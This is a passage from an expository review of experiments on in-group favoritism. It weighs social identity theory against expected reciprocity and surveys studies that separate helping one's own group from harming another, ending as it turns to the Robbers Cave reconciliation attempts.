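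Researchers have had a similar dispute over identification. The theory seems to imply that people who identify more with their group should favor it more. Steve Hinkle and Brown reviewed 14 studies in 1990 and found an average correlation of about 0.08, close to zero. They proposed that the link holds mainly for people who value the collective and whose groups habitually compare themselves with others. Three early studies supported this, with an average correlation of 0.55 for such people and 0.05 for their opposites, but a later study found the reverse. A meta-analysis of 15 tests put the overall correlation at 0.23, so identification accounted for about 5% of the variation in bias. Turner objected that these studies were mostly correlational and that such a link was never part of the original theory. Perhaps it wasn't, but if neither self-esteem nor identification has to predict favoritism,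 it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

### Expecting favors back

Tajfel's boys gained nothing from their own choices, but they were paid according to the choices of the other boys. Rabbie, Schot and Visser (1989), in *Social identity theory*, thought that both critics and supporters had overlooked this. They argued that people in these experiments are trying to earn money. Someone who expects members of his own group to favor one another may favor them in return.

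Here is an example of how this would work. Anna is one of four people in the Red group, and there are four more in the Blue group. Each person divides ten coins between one Red and one Blue member picked at random, and nobody can pay himself. Let $r$ be the number of coins that the other Reds give to a Red, and $b$ the number that Blues give to a Red. Each of the three other Reds has a one-in-three chance of drawing Anna, and each of the four Blues has a one-in-four chance, so on average she earns

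$$3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times r + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times b = r + b$$

If everyone divides the coins equally, Anna earns $5 + 5 = 10$ coins. If the other Reds give seven coins to Reds while the Blues still divide equally, she earns $7 + 5 = 12$, so she benefits when the other Reds favor their group. But she gains nothing by giving seven coins to a Red herself, because her earnings depend only on what others give her. Her choice can't influence theirs, because they don't know what she chose.

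Suppose the experimenter pays Anna ten coins before she starts and tells her that nobody's choices will change that amount. She still divides coins between a Red and a Blue, and can still compare the two groups, but she can no longer hope to get something back. In a further version, only the Blues decide what she earns, and the two theories predict opposite choices.

| Who decides what Anna earns | Social identity theory | Expected reciprocity |
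|---|---|---|
| Members of both groups | She favors Red | She favors Red, since she expects only Reds to look after her |
| Nobody, because her pay is fixed | She favors Red | She divides the coins equally |
| Only Blue members | She favors Red | She favors Blue |

Rabbie and colleagues varied which group their subjects depended on, much as in the first and last rows of the table. Subjects who depended on only one group gave more to that group, whether it was their own or the other one.

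Karp, Jin and colleagues (1993), in *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, tested the middle row. When subjects' own payment no longer depended on others, the favoritism disappeared. Karp and colleagues call the behavior in the usual experiment a "quasi-strategy", meaning a self-interested strategy that can't succeed. They argue that people think it can succeed because they depend on one another.

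If so, only people who make this mistake should favor their group. *Bilateral dependency and the minimal group paradigm* (Jin, Yamagishi and Kiyonari, 1996) reports two further experiments. In the first, subjects again favored their group when they and the recipients depended on one another, but not when the subjects' own pay didn't depend on anyone. In the second, among subjects in the usual situation, only those who felt they had some control over what they would receive favored their group. This second result rules out some other effects of fixing the pay as explanations for the missing favoritism. However, the experimenters didn't decide who would feel in control, and people who feel in control may differ in other ways, such as taking the task more seriously.

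Toshio Yamagishi, who co-wrote both papers, and his colleagues later described this widespread misunderstanding of a simple payment rule as a habit that usually benefits people. In ordinary life, someone who helps a colleague often gets help later, perhaps from a different colleague who has heard about it, and someone who never helps gets a bad reputation. People who carry this habit into a laboratory, where nobody will ever know what they did, will favor their group even though they gain nothing by it.

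### Objections to the payment experiments

A supporter of social identity theory could argue that fixing a person's pay not only removes her hope of a return but also separates her situation from that of the rest of her group. People discriminate more when group members share a common fate, so Anna may care less about the Reds once she is the only one whose earnings are safe. Her favoritism would then disappear because she no longer identified with her group. This is a fair objection to a simple comparison of fixed and dependent pay, but it explains less easily why some people in Rabbie's experiment favored the other group.

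Unlike some other researchers, Platow and colleagues found in 1990 no significant difference in how people allocated money when they varied who controlled whose payment. People who generally cared about others preferred fair divisions, and competitive people preferred biased ones. Nearly everyone rated their own group more favorably, however they divided the money.

That last finding may help reconcile the two theories. *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context* (Imada, Ito and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1996 experiments by Jin and colleagues also showed that how people divided money didn't match how they rated the groups. People neither gain nor lose money by thinking well of their group, so there is no reason for expected favors to affect their ratings. Social identity theory might be right about the ratings even if reciprocity explains much of the sharing.

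In a Japanese-language paper, Makimura and Yamagishi (2003) reported an exception. They repeated the 1993 experiment with people who had dealt with one another, and these people favored their group even when their own payment didn't depend on it. Makimura and Yamagishi concluded that their results fitted neither theory. One possible reason is that people who have worked together come to like each other, or feel they owe each other something, and would help without expecting anything in return. If so, reciprocity may be a better explanation for the favoritism of Tajfel's strangers than for that of Sherif's campers.

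### When the other person doesn't know

Researchers can also remove the expectation of a returned favor by controlling what people know. Suppose Anna plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma with Ben, and both know that they are Reds. She may expect Ben to cooperate because she is a Red. Now suppose Anna knows Ben is a Red, but Ben knows nothing about her, and Anna knows this. Ben has no reason to treat her as a fellow Red, so the theory of expected reciprocity predicts that she will treat him like anyone else. Social identity theory predicts that she will still favor him because he is a Red.

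Imada and colleagues report that several experiments support the reciprocity explanation, since people favored their group only when they could expect cooperation from their partner or had a reputation to protect. These experiments make a cleaner comparison than ones that fix someone's pay, because Anna and Ben have the same stakes in both versions.

This explanation is incomplete, because in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, expecting Ben to cooperate gives Anna no selfish reason to cooperate. She earns more by defecting whatever he does. The theory fills this gap, as Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues (2026) describe in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, by proposing that people who meet a member of their own group treat their interests as aligned and expect the other person to do the same. On this account, the label leads people to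 treat the situation as a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other one cooperates. That makes beliefs and preferences harder to separate than the formula with $w$ and $q$ suggests, because someone who would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit him has a preference that depends on a belief.

### Combining the experiments

The largest body of evidence on the dispute comes from *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014). The overall $d$ of 0.32 combines quite different kinds of game. To test the two theories, they separated games in which the players affect each other's earnings from games such as the dictator game, in which one player divides money with another who cannot affect the split.

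| Kind of game | $d$ | Chance that a random in-group partner gets better treatment than a random out-group partner |
|---|---|---|
| Only one player decides, as in the dictator game | 0.19 | 55% |
| Players depend on each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.42 | 62% |

(The percentages again assume bell-shaped scores.)

Favoritism was about twice as large when the other player could return the favor. It was also larger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did, and larger when they moved at the same time than when one moved first. The last result makes sense if people use the label to guess what their partner will do, since a player who has already seen her partner's move doesn't need to guess.

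These comparisons mostly support expected reciprocity, but the $d$ of 0.19 suggests that people favor their own group a little even when they can get nothing back, as social identity theory predicts. Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010), in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, treat such generosity as a way to keep a good name within the group, which people may do out of habit even when nobody is watching. But this answer could explain favoritism in any experiment, however anonymous, so it protects Yamagishi's theory in the same way that Turner's replies protect his own.

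As in any meta-analysis of this kind, the comparison is also limited because researchers weren't randomly assigned to use dictator games or prisoner's dilemmas. If those who chose the prisoner's dilemma more often studied rival nations or used larger stakes, for example, the gap between 0.19 and 0.42 would partly reflect those differences. Experiments that vary the payment rule or the players' knowledge within one study avoid this problem and support the same conclusion, which makes it more credible than the meta-analysis alone would.

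### One shared label or two

A later experiment by Imada and colleagues is harder to explain by expected reciprocity. They gave each person two arbitrary labels, A or B and X or Y, so a partner could share both labels, one, or neither.

As Imada and colleagues read the reciprocity theory, people should cooperate equally with partners who share one label and partners who share two, because one shared label is enough to show that a partner belongs to the circle in which people return favors. Social identity theory predicts that cooperation rises steadily with the number of shared labels, because a partner who shares only one of the two labels is less clearly one of "us".

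People cooperated most with partners who shared both labels, less with those who shared one, and least with those who shared neither. This favors social identity theory, though it doesn't count heavily against the general idea of reciprocity. If someone is unsure whether a label like "A" means anything to their partner, a second shared label gives them another reason to hope the partner will cooperate. Imada and colleagues did find some evidence that people's expectations of cooperation explained part of the effect. The results fit a version of reciprocity theory in which people think in probabilities, but not one in which they treat group membership as all-or-nothing.

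### Doing what groups are supposed to do

Tajfel's first explanation was simpler than either of these. In 1970 he suggested that people learn a general norm of favoring their own group and follow it when an experimenter divides them into groups. He soon gave it up, with good reason. People also learn a norm of fairness, so norms can explain either a biased division or an equal one. A theory of norms can't predict which will occur unless it specifies in advance which norm people will follow.

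Experimenters can change how much people discriminate by changing the norm. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues note that people discriminate more when researchers prompt them to see the other group as immoral or remind them of loyalty or competition. It is less clear that a norm causes the discrimination when nobody has mentioned one.

The number of groups may also suggest a norm. When Hartstone and Augoustinos divided people into three groups instead of two, they found no significant favoritism. Two groups may remind people of a match between two teams, where everyone knows how to act. Neither of the main theories obviously explains why a third group should matter, since people can still compare their group with the others and hope for favors from fellow members. But a single nonsignificant result could also be due to chance.

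Hogg and colleagues told schoolboys exactly what to aim for, so their results help show whether people simply do what the experimenter wants. Boys told to get as many points as possible for their own group should have ignored the other group's points. Instead, they tried to maximize their group's lead over the other group, with an average pull score of 6.2 out of a possible 12. Boys told to get as many points as possible for both groups together mostly made the payments more equal, which often gives a lower total.

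The boys seem to have taken "compete" to mean beating the other side and "cooperate" to mean sharing equally, as they would in a playground. This is evidence against blind obedience, and quite good evidence that people bring norms from elsewhere into the laboratory.

After the experiment, Lemyre and Smith asked their students what they thought it was about. None of the 130 who answered suggested a link between discrimination and self-esteem, so those students can't have been trying to confirm that hypothesis. They might still have guessed that a student in Group Red was supposed to favor Red.

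### Making sense of a strange situation

Hogg and Abrams later proposed that people dislike uncertainty about who they are and how to behave. Someone who has just been told he is in Group Red, for no reason he can see, is quite uncertain about both. Treating Reds and Blues differently gives the groups a meaning and gives him a place in one of them. In this account, people feel better after favoring their group because they are less uncertain, and self-esteem doesn't have to be a motive.

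If this is right, people who are used to the situation should discriminate less. Brown reports that in 1999 Hogg and Barbara-Ann Mullin found consistently less discrimination among people with previous experience of a minimal-group setting. The effect on self-esteem was less consistent. But practice could also reduce favoritism under the reciprocity theory, because someone who has filled in one booklet has had time to notice that his choices don't affect what he earns.

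Lemyre and Smith's results only partly support this explanation. The drop in self-esteem among students who had received a label but not yet used it looks like discomfort with an unexplained situation. But students who had to give both groups equal points had the lowest self-esteem of all, even though they used the labels on page after page, so using the labels evidently wasn't enough to make them feel better. Lemyre and Smith therefore thought this explanation was weaker than the one based on threat, though they didn't think they could decide between the two from their experiment.

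### Expecting one's group to be like oneself

The last explanation doesn't require rivalry. Most people think fairly well of themselves. A Red who knows nothing about the other Reds may assume that they are like her, and therefore honest, friendly and good at their jobs. She doesn't assume this about the Blues, so she rates them as average. She appears to favor her group, although she hasn't compared the two groups.

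In *Self-Anchoring and Differentiation Processes In the Minimal Group Paradigm*, Cadinu and Rothbart tried to separate people's tendency to assume their own group is like them from a tendency to assume that two groups must be opposites. In three experiments, they told people what one group was like and asked them to guess what the other was like. Some participants belonged to one of the groups and others belonged to neither. Anyone told that one group is tidy might guess that the other is messy, but only members can use themselves as a guide to their own group.

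Otten describes later work by Ruth van Veelen and colleagues that supports the idea. When people joined a new group they knew nothing about, how much they identified with it depended on how far they projected their own traits onto it. When the researchers also told them what the group was supposedly like, identification depended more on how far they saw the group's traits in themselves. So people seem to use themselves as a guide mainly when they have no better information, as is always the case in a minimal-group experiment.

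If people project their opinion of themselves onto an unknown group, those with high self-esteem should favor it most. This self-projection prediction differs from the one about self-esteem that Rubin and Hewstone found little support for. Falk's comparison of Americans and Japanese fits self-projection, since self-esteem explained part of the difference. But a good opinion of the Reds doesn't explain why anyone would give a Red fewer points to keep a Blue further behind.

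### Comparing the explanations

The table shows how well each explanation accounts for the main findings. "Partly" means that the explanation needs an extra assumption.

| Finding | Social identity | Expected reciprocity | Norms and demand | Uncertainty | Self-projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People favor a group that they know is random | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some people give up in-group points for a bigger lead | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
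| Favoritism vanishes in some experiments when people's own pay is fixed | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Favoritism is weaker when the partner doesn't know one's group | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| A little favoritism remains when nobody can return a favor | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People cooperate more with partners who share two labels than one | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
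| People rate their own group better whoever controls their pay | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Low self-esteem rarely increases favoritism | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Previous experience of the setting reduces favoritism | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |

Column totals would be misleading, because the findings differ in importance and several explanations are marked "yes" for a finding only because they have nothing to do with it. Expected reciprocity, for instance, makes no prediction about self-esteem. The third and fourth rows should count the most, since they come from experiments designed so that the two main theories predict different results. These rows suggest that a good part of the favoritism in how people share comes from their belief that they will be looked after in return, and that people who lose this belief will often share more equally.

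Reciprocity doesn't easily explain the small favoritism that remains, and it barely explains people's opinions of their group. Social identity and self-projection explain those opinions better. Evidence that people will accept a smaller payoff to widen their group's lead would be the best reason to prefer social identity, but it isn't strong enough.

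## Experiments that separate favoring one's own group from harming the other

Most minimal-group experiments give people no chance to hurt the other group. When they have the chance, people divided only by an arbitrary label rarely take it. Harm is more common when the other group is a rival in a contest, a moral enemy or a possible attacker.

### Attachment without hatred

In 1906 the sociologist William Graham Sumner argued that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders have the same cause. He thought that scarce resources led people to form groups and fight other groups, and that the threat from outsiders kept peace within each group. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued instead that attachment to one's own group comes first, and that people who feel it may regard other groups with anything from mild liking to hatred.

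Brewer agreed with Allport and explained why people might form groups without having enemies. Humans can't survive alone, so they have to exchange food, information and help, but anyone who helps everybody will be exploited. A group boundary is a practical compromise, because members can help anyone inside it, including strangers, and expect help in return. Members of such a group need to know who belongs to it, but they can be indifferent to everyone else.

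This argument shows only that groups could have arisen without hostility, and in some evolutionary models loyalty and aggression develop together. But the argument implies that people who can help their own group without hurting the other should usually do so, which researchers can test.

Brewer thought attachment to one's own group could lead to hostility toward others. As a group grows, its customs take on moral authority, and its members may come to see people with other customs as bad and not merely different. Leaders who want power can exploit the fact that members already trust each other more than outsiders. Comparison can also cause conflict when groups want to excel at the same thing. Two towns that both want the best orchestra can't both succeed, while a town proud of its music can get along with one proud of its cooking.

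Brewer expected the worst conflicts in societies split in two by a single division, such as religion. Where several divisions cross, an opponent in one dispute may be an ally in the next. When Brewer and Michael Silver asked more than 200 American students about their most important groups, the students' religious, ethnic, gender and political memberships were essentially uncorrelated. The divisions therefore crossed for these students, but this finding doesn't show that crossing divisions prevent conflict.

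### Handing out unpleasant things

Suppose a student in the Red group has to divide 20 coins between a Red and a Blue. If she gives the Red 12 and the Blue 8, the Red is four coins ahead. Now suppose she has to divide 20 seconds of unpleasant noise. If she gives the Red 8 seconds and the Blue 12, the Red is again better off by four. A person who only wants her group to come out ahead should be equally biased in both tasks.

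People in minimal-group experiments usually favor their own group when they hand out rewards. According to Brewer, this bias essentially disappeared when people handed out costs or other unpleasant outcomes, a difference that Amélie Mummendey and colleagues reported in 1992. Researchers call it the positive-negative asymmetry.

One explanation is that people have a stronger norm against unfairness when someone will suffer. Blanz, Mummendey and Otten asked outside observers to judge how members of two groups divided pleasant and unpleasant things. The observers thought equal division was the most appropriate choice for both. For unpleasant things, they thought favoring one's own group was the least appropriate choice, and they mostly expected people to favor the other group.

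The same three psychologists looked for conditions that bring the bias back. In three studies, participants whose group was inferior or in the minority favored it when handing out unpleasant things as well as pleasant ones. In a separate study, 276 participants rated the groups on good and bad traits, and the bias on bad traits appeared only when a group was both inferior and in the minority. It also appeared in another experiment when participants identified strongly with their group and the experimenters emphasized that the two groups were alike in size and status. Blanz and colleagues found that people in ordinary minimal groups tend to overestimate their own group's size and status. Perhaps they are fair because they don't feel threatened.

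Other research gives less support for the asymmetry. Buhl (1999), in *Positive-Negative Asymmetry in Social Discrimination*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that the bias was smaller for unpleasant outcomes but still present. Amiot and Bourhis (2003), in *Discrimination and the Positive-Negative Asymmetry Effect*, found no asymmetry among 257 participants, who discriminated with both pleasant and unpleasant outcomes. This result is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on norms, because the participants had stronger norms against discrimination when the outcomes were unpleasant but evidently didn't follow them. Amiot and Bourhis suggest that an ideology that justifies discrimination offset these norms.

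Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed 84 experiments, 13 of which varied the kind of outcome. They gave each experiment 1 if the variation clearly increased discrimination, 0.5 if the evidence was mixed and 0 if it had no effect. The average for these 13 was 0.42, the lowest of any category. Two of the experiments contradict each other. In one, the asymmetry between rewards and penalties appeared only after group members had talked and agreed on how to behave, while in the other it disappeared once they talked. The score is a rough guide, since it counts a small study as much as a large one and some of the 13 varied something other than reward or penalty, such as whether money was a bonus or a wage. Otten's conclusion that a bare label has no reliable effect on penalties seems about right. Bias is weaker with penalties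 than with rewards, but it doesn't always disappear.

A biased split of penalties is also no clearer evidence of hostility than a biased split of coins, because a student who gives a Blue 12 seconds of noise may only want to spare a fellow Red.

### A game with separate choices for helping and hurting

In 2008 Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that can separate these motives. Two groups of three play against each other. Each player can keep some money, spend it to help their own group, or spend the same amount to give their own group the same help and also hurt the other group. The table shows the payoffs, in euros, from a later version in Weisel and Böhm's *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015).

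| Choice | The player gets | Each teammate gets | Each opponent gets | Each player's total if all six choose this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Help own group | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Help own group and hurt the other | 20 | 20 | −20 | 0 |

Helping costs the player 20 euros and gives the two teammates 40 euros in total. The harmful option helps the in-group exactly as much as the harmless one, so a player who chooses it must want the other group to lose money or want a bigger lead over it. Because the harm costs nothing extra, a player with even a slight wish to hurt the other group has no financial reason to hold back, which makes hostility easy to find in this game.

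Halevy and colleagues compared a game in which players could help their own group without hurting the other group with an older game in which every contribution hurt the other group. Players in the older game still contributed about 30% of what they had. When they had the harmless option, contributions to the harmful one fell to about 6%, while total contributions rose. Across this experiment and a later repeated version, players contributed 35% to 55% in total, mostly to the harmless option, and kept the rest.

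This fits Brewer's argument well. In the older game, most of what looked like aggression came from people who wanted to help their teammates and had no other way to do it. Some players who kept their money may also have been unwilling to hurt strangers, which would explain why more people contributed once they could do so without hurting anyone.

The result counts against a strong reading of social identity theory. If people mainly wanted their group to be ahead, they should have chosen the harmful option, which increases the in-group's lead at no cost to the in-group. Weisel and Böhm report that harm stayed rare in the repeated version even after several rounds in which players could help their group only by hurting the other. But these were temporary groups of strangers, so people with real enemies might behave differently.

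### Football fans and party supporters

Weisel and Böhm recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs, 63% of whom went to all or most home games. Each played in a group of three fans of the same club. Their opponents, assigned at random, were fans of the same club, of another club with no special rivalry, or of the club's historic rival, such as Schalke for a Dortmund fan. One Schalke fan described Dortmund fans as "bad people, just bad people." The groups existed only online, and the researchers paid only six participants, drawn at random.

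They also added a version of the game that replaced the option to hurt the other group with an option to help both groups. Helping both groups cost the player the same as helping only the in-group and benefited teammates equally. A player who helped only the in-group had therefore chosen not to help the opponents, even though doing so would have cost nothing extra.

In the original game, 56% of fans helped their own group harmlessly, 23% hurt the other group and 21% kept their money. In the new version, 53% helped both groups, 35% helped only their own and 12% kept the money. These fans were much more willing to harm the other group than the laboratory players were, but not because they hated their rivals.

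In the second study, 1,550 students played in groups that supported the same German political party. Some faced supporters of the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party that supporters of the four mainstream parties saw as morally opposed to them. Weisel and Böhm estimated how the opponent affected players' choices with a logistic regression, which adds up coefficients into a score $x$ and converts it into a probability:

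$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Their coefficients imply the following shares among players who didn't keep their money.

| Opponents | Chose to hurt them (original game) | Refused to help them for free (new version) |
|---|---|---|
| **Football fans** | | |
| Fans of the same club | 33% | 13% |
| Fans of another club | 22% | 37% |
| Fans of the historic rival | 33% | 67% |
| **Students** | | |
| Supporters of the same party | 11% | 15% |
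| Supporters of a friendly party | 11% | 29% |
| Supporters of a rival party | 17% | 33% |
| Supporters of the NPD | 49% | 85% |

Fans who faced supporters of their own club hurt them about as often as other fans hurt supporters of the historic rival. Each combination of game and opponent had only about 44 fans, so the percentages could easily be off by about 15 points. Still, the results show no sign that club rivalry makes people more willing to take money from the other side. Some fans may have treated any three opponents as a team to beat.

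Rivalry clearly affected whether fans refused to help their opponents. Hurting the three opponents or refusing to help them leaves them with 60 euros less than the alternative would, and neither choice costs the player anything extra. Yet about twice as many fans were willing to refuse help to their historic rival as to take money away. Weisel and Böhm suggest that people blame themselves less for failing to help than for doing harm.

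Someone who never gets help may not care much about this difference. *With malice toward none* (2014), a review by Anthony Greenwald and Thomas Pettigrew, argues that unequal treatment can come at least as readily from helping members of an advantaged group as from harming others. The football results show how easily this can happen, though refusing free help to a rival isn't purely favoritism, because it does nothing for one's own group.

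The NPD results are the best evidence in these studies of willingness to harm. About half of the contributing students chose to hurt NPD supporters, compared with 11% who hurt supporters of their own party. Because opponents were assigned at random, their politics must have caused most of this difference. It is less certain that moral disapproval was the reason, because students might also have seen the NPD as dangerous or expected its supporters to hurt them. Even against NPD supporters, about half of the contributors chose not to do harm, although it would have cost them nothing.

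### Generosity, envy and punishment

The games described so far allow only a few choices, so they can't show how much people value a coin for someone in the other group. Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, estimated this with 24 two-person games and 562 participants, mostly students at the University of Michigan. In the main version, they first divided students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Group members then helped one another in an online chat to guess who had painted two more pictures, and everyone divided tokens between other people. These groups were therefore a little more than minimal. A control group played only the games, without any labels.

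Chen and Li assume that a player weighs her own payoff against the other player's:

$$\text{value} = w \times \text{other's payoff} + (1 - w) \times \text{own payoff}$$

A player with a positive $w$ cares about the other player, and one with a negative $w$ would like the other player to have less. They estimated $w$ separately for players who were ahead and players who were behind. A player who is ahead and has a positive $w$ will give up a coin if the other player gains at least $(1-w)/w$ coins. A player who is behind and has a negative $w$ will pay a coin if this makes the other player lose at least $(1-w)/(-w)$ coins.

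| Other player | $w$ when ahead | Coins the other must gain for each coin given up | $w$ when behind | Coins the other must lose for each coin spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member | 0.474 | 1.1 | −0.008 | None: weight close to zero |
| Stranger, no groups | 0.427 | 1.3 | −0.049 | 21 |
| Out-group member | 0.323 | 2.1 | −0.112 | 10 |

A student who was ahead would make a sacrifice for an in-group member if he gained slightly more than she lost, but for an out-group member only if he gained about twice what she lost. Students who were behind showed some envy of out-group members and almost none of in-group members. This envy is a form of hostility, but a weak one, since a student would give up one coin to hurt an out-group member only if that destroyed about ten of his.

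Students who were ahead cared less about out-group members than the controls cared about strangers. This is hard to reconcile with Brewer's view, since labels that only made people kinder to their own group would have left out-group members treated like strangers. Compared with the control group, the weight was 0.104 lower for the out-group and 0.047 higher for the in-group, so about two thirds of the gap between the two came from treating the out-group worse. But the control sessions were shorter and left out the chat and the practice in dividing tokens. Any of these differences could have changed how students played, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

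Students were 19 percentage points more likely to reward a kind act by an in-group member than one by an out-group member, and 13 points less likely to punish an in-group member for an unkind act. The second difference could mean that students were lenient with their own group or harsh with the other group. They were also 32 points less likely to punish when doing so cost them a dollar more.

When little binds group members together, membership may not even change how much they cooperate. Chen and Li cite an experiment by Gary Charness, Luca Rigotti and Aldo Rustichini in which people given only a group label cooperated about equally with their own group and the other group in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants treated the groups differently only when the experimenters made membership more prominent.

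### Platoons with and without a contest

Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier studied more substantial groups, platoons in the Swiss Army. In 2006 they reported that soldiers cooperated more with members of their own platoon, and that observers punished a selfish player more severely if his victim came from the observer's platoon. This harsher punishment is still a fairly mild form of favoritism, because the observer is defending a comrade against someone who has done something wrong.

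In a 2012 study with Matthias Sutter, they examined competition between platoons. Without cues of competition, soldiers mostly punished selfish behavior. With such cues, they punished members of other platoons more harshly, including those who had cooperated, even though punishing cost the punisher money. Competition also made soldiers more cooperative within their own platoons.

This study is close to the experiment that Sherif's camps lacked, because it compares established groups with and without a contest. The results support realistic conflict theory, and the harm is much clearer than in an ordinary allocation task. However, the participants were officers in training who had lived and worked together in an institution that prepares people to fight. The study is not evidence that strangers with a Klee or Kandinsky label would respond the same way.

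### Why groups compete harder than individuals

In 2003 Tim Wildschut and colleagues combined 130 comparisons in which either two individuals or two groups played a game such as the prisoner's dilemma. Groups generally competed more than individuals did. Researchers usually attribute this to fear of being exploited by the other group and greed, the hope of exploiting it.

A prisoner's dilemma can't separate fear from greed, because both lead to defection. Suppose each side gets 4 coins if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets nothing. A group that defects may be afraid of getting nothing or may want the 6 coins.

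Chester Insko, John Schopler and colleagues therefore added an option to withdraw. For example, both sides might get 3 coins if either withdraws. A group that expects the other side to defect does better by withdrawing, which gets it 3 coins instead of 2. It has reason to defect only if it hopes the other side will cooperate. Groups chose both withdrawal and defection more often than individuals did, which suggests that groups are both more fearful and greedier.

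Wildschut and colleagues found that the gap in competitiveness between groups and individuals was larger against an opponent programmed always to cooperate than against one that responded in kind. This is more evidence of greed, since people have no reason to fear an opponent who always cooperates. The gap was also larger when the two sides' interests conflicted more, when they could communicate freely, and when members decided together instead of separately. When members decide together, they share the selfish choice with others and can tell themselves that they are making it for the group.

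But a group can defect out of greed without being hostile. Defecting to get 6 coins makes the other side worse off, and the group might be just as happy if an experimenter paid the extra coins. The meta-analysis is good evidence that people acting as a group will accept more harm to others in pursuit of a gain, but it provides little evidence about whether they want to cause that harm.

### Attacking first out of fear

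Fear can lead to an attack even when neither side can gain from a fight. In 2013 Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment in which two players each had some money and a button. Pressing it cost a player a little money, destroyed more of the other player's, and prevented the other player from striking back. If neither pressed, both kept their money.

Let $c$ be the cost of pressing the button, $L$ the loss from being struck, and $p$ the chance that the other player will strike if she waits. A player who cares only about her own money will strike first when

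$$pL > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If she would lose ten times as much by being attacked as by attacking, she should attack once she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of being attacked. The other player can work this out too, which gives him a reason to strike first. Two peaceful people can end up attacking each other because neither can be sure the other won't attack.

To separate fear from spite, the researchers took away one player's button, so the other player had nothing to fear and no reason to attack except a wish to do damage. Attacks were less common in this version. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi used the game in 2017 with 176 people in minimal groups and again found that fear led to attacks but spite didn't. People were also no more likely to attack an out-group member than an in-group member.

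This last finding is surprising because people in other games expect better treatment from their own group, as the theory of expected reciprocity holds. Participants in this experiment should therefore have feared in-group members less and attacked them less. Perhaps a label makes people hope for favors from their own group without making them expect violence from outsiders. The finding is still good evidence that a label alone doesn't produce aggression, even when many people are ready to attack.

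Contests between whole groups also involve loyalty. In 2016 Robert Böhm, Hannes Rusch and Özgür Gürerk found that people were more willing to attack another group when it might attack theirs, and concluded that much of this aggression was defensive. In another experiment that year, Carsten De Dreu and colleagues assigned one group to attack and the other to defend. Defenders contributed more and coordinated better than attackers. Leaders may so often describe an attack as self-defense partly because people will do more to protect their group than to enrich it.

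### Which conditions turn preference into harm

The table ranks the conditions by how good the evidence is that each one leads people to harm another group, starting with the best.

| Condition | Evidence that it leads to harm | Main counterevidence |
|---|---|---|
| The other side may attack | People strike first more often when the opponent can strike | In minimal groups, they strike in-group members just as often |
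| Established groups compete | Soldiers paid to punish cooperative outsiders; raids at two of Sherif's camps | Boys at Middle Grove made peace during a contest |
| The other group seems immoral | Half of contributing students hurt NPD supporters | The other half refused to; the NPD may also have seemed threatening |
| One's own group is inferior or small | Bias returns when people hand out unpleasant things | Results conflict, and people may only be protecting their own side |
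| A norm favors rivalry | Boys at Robbers Cave attacked with their leaders' consent | Most experiments on norms measured sharing, not harm |
| People act as a group | Groups compete more than individuals in 130 comparisons | Competing for a gain isn't the same as wanting to harm |
| People have only a label | Some bias in penalties; more envy of the out-group in Chen and Li's study | About 6% harmful contributions in the Halevy game |

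Threat ranks first because researchers changed only whether the opponent could attack, and the attacks clearly did damage. The evidence on competition is more specific to groups, but it depends heavily on studies of one army and a few summer camps. Threat and competition often occur together, since a rival for a prize might also cheat or retaliate.

Inferior status ranks lower despite more research because the 17 experiments on status that Pechar and Kranton found had conflicting results. Some of the better evidence comes from the Halevy game, in which Weisel and Böhm found that people whose group was worse off were more willing to hurt the other group. The evidence on norms is also mixed. Reminders from an experimenter can increase discrimination, but none of the three experiments in which group members worked out their own norm found an increase.

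Averages may also hide large differences between people. Kranton and Sanders (2017), in *Groupy versus Non-Groupy Social Preferences*, argue that bias may depend more on the individual than on the history or nature of the division between groups. This matters more for hostility than for sharing, because one person can start a fight. Suppose that only 6% of people would harm an out-group without provocation. In a group of 11, the chance that at least one member would do so is

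$$1 - 0.94^{11} \approx 0.49$$

So even if nearly everyone has peaceful intentions, about half of such groups would contain someone willing to burn the other side's flag. The victims would then have a real grievance, and it wouldn't take an unusually hostile person to start the next attack.

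## Experiments on reducing hostility

After the tournament and the raids, the staff at Robbers Cave tried to make peace between the Rattlers and the Eagles. Sherif and colleagues call this the main objective of the study. The boys did not become friendlier when they met for meals and films, but they did over several days of working on problems that affected both groups. Later experiments with proper comparison groups support part of this result. People who play or work alongside members of another group often come to like them, but their attitudes toward the rest of that group change much less.

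### Seven meetings

A popular idea at the time was that hostile groups would get along if they spent pleasant time together as equals. The staff tested this with seven meetings in two days. The two groups arrived at each meeting at about the same time, and the counselors walked off and pretended to be busy.

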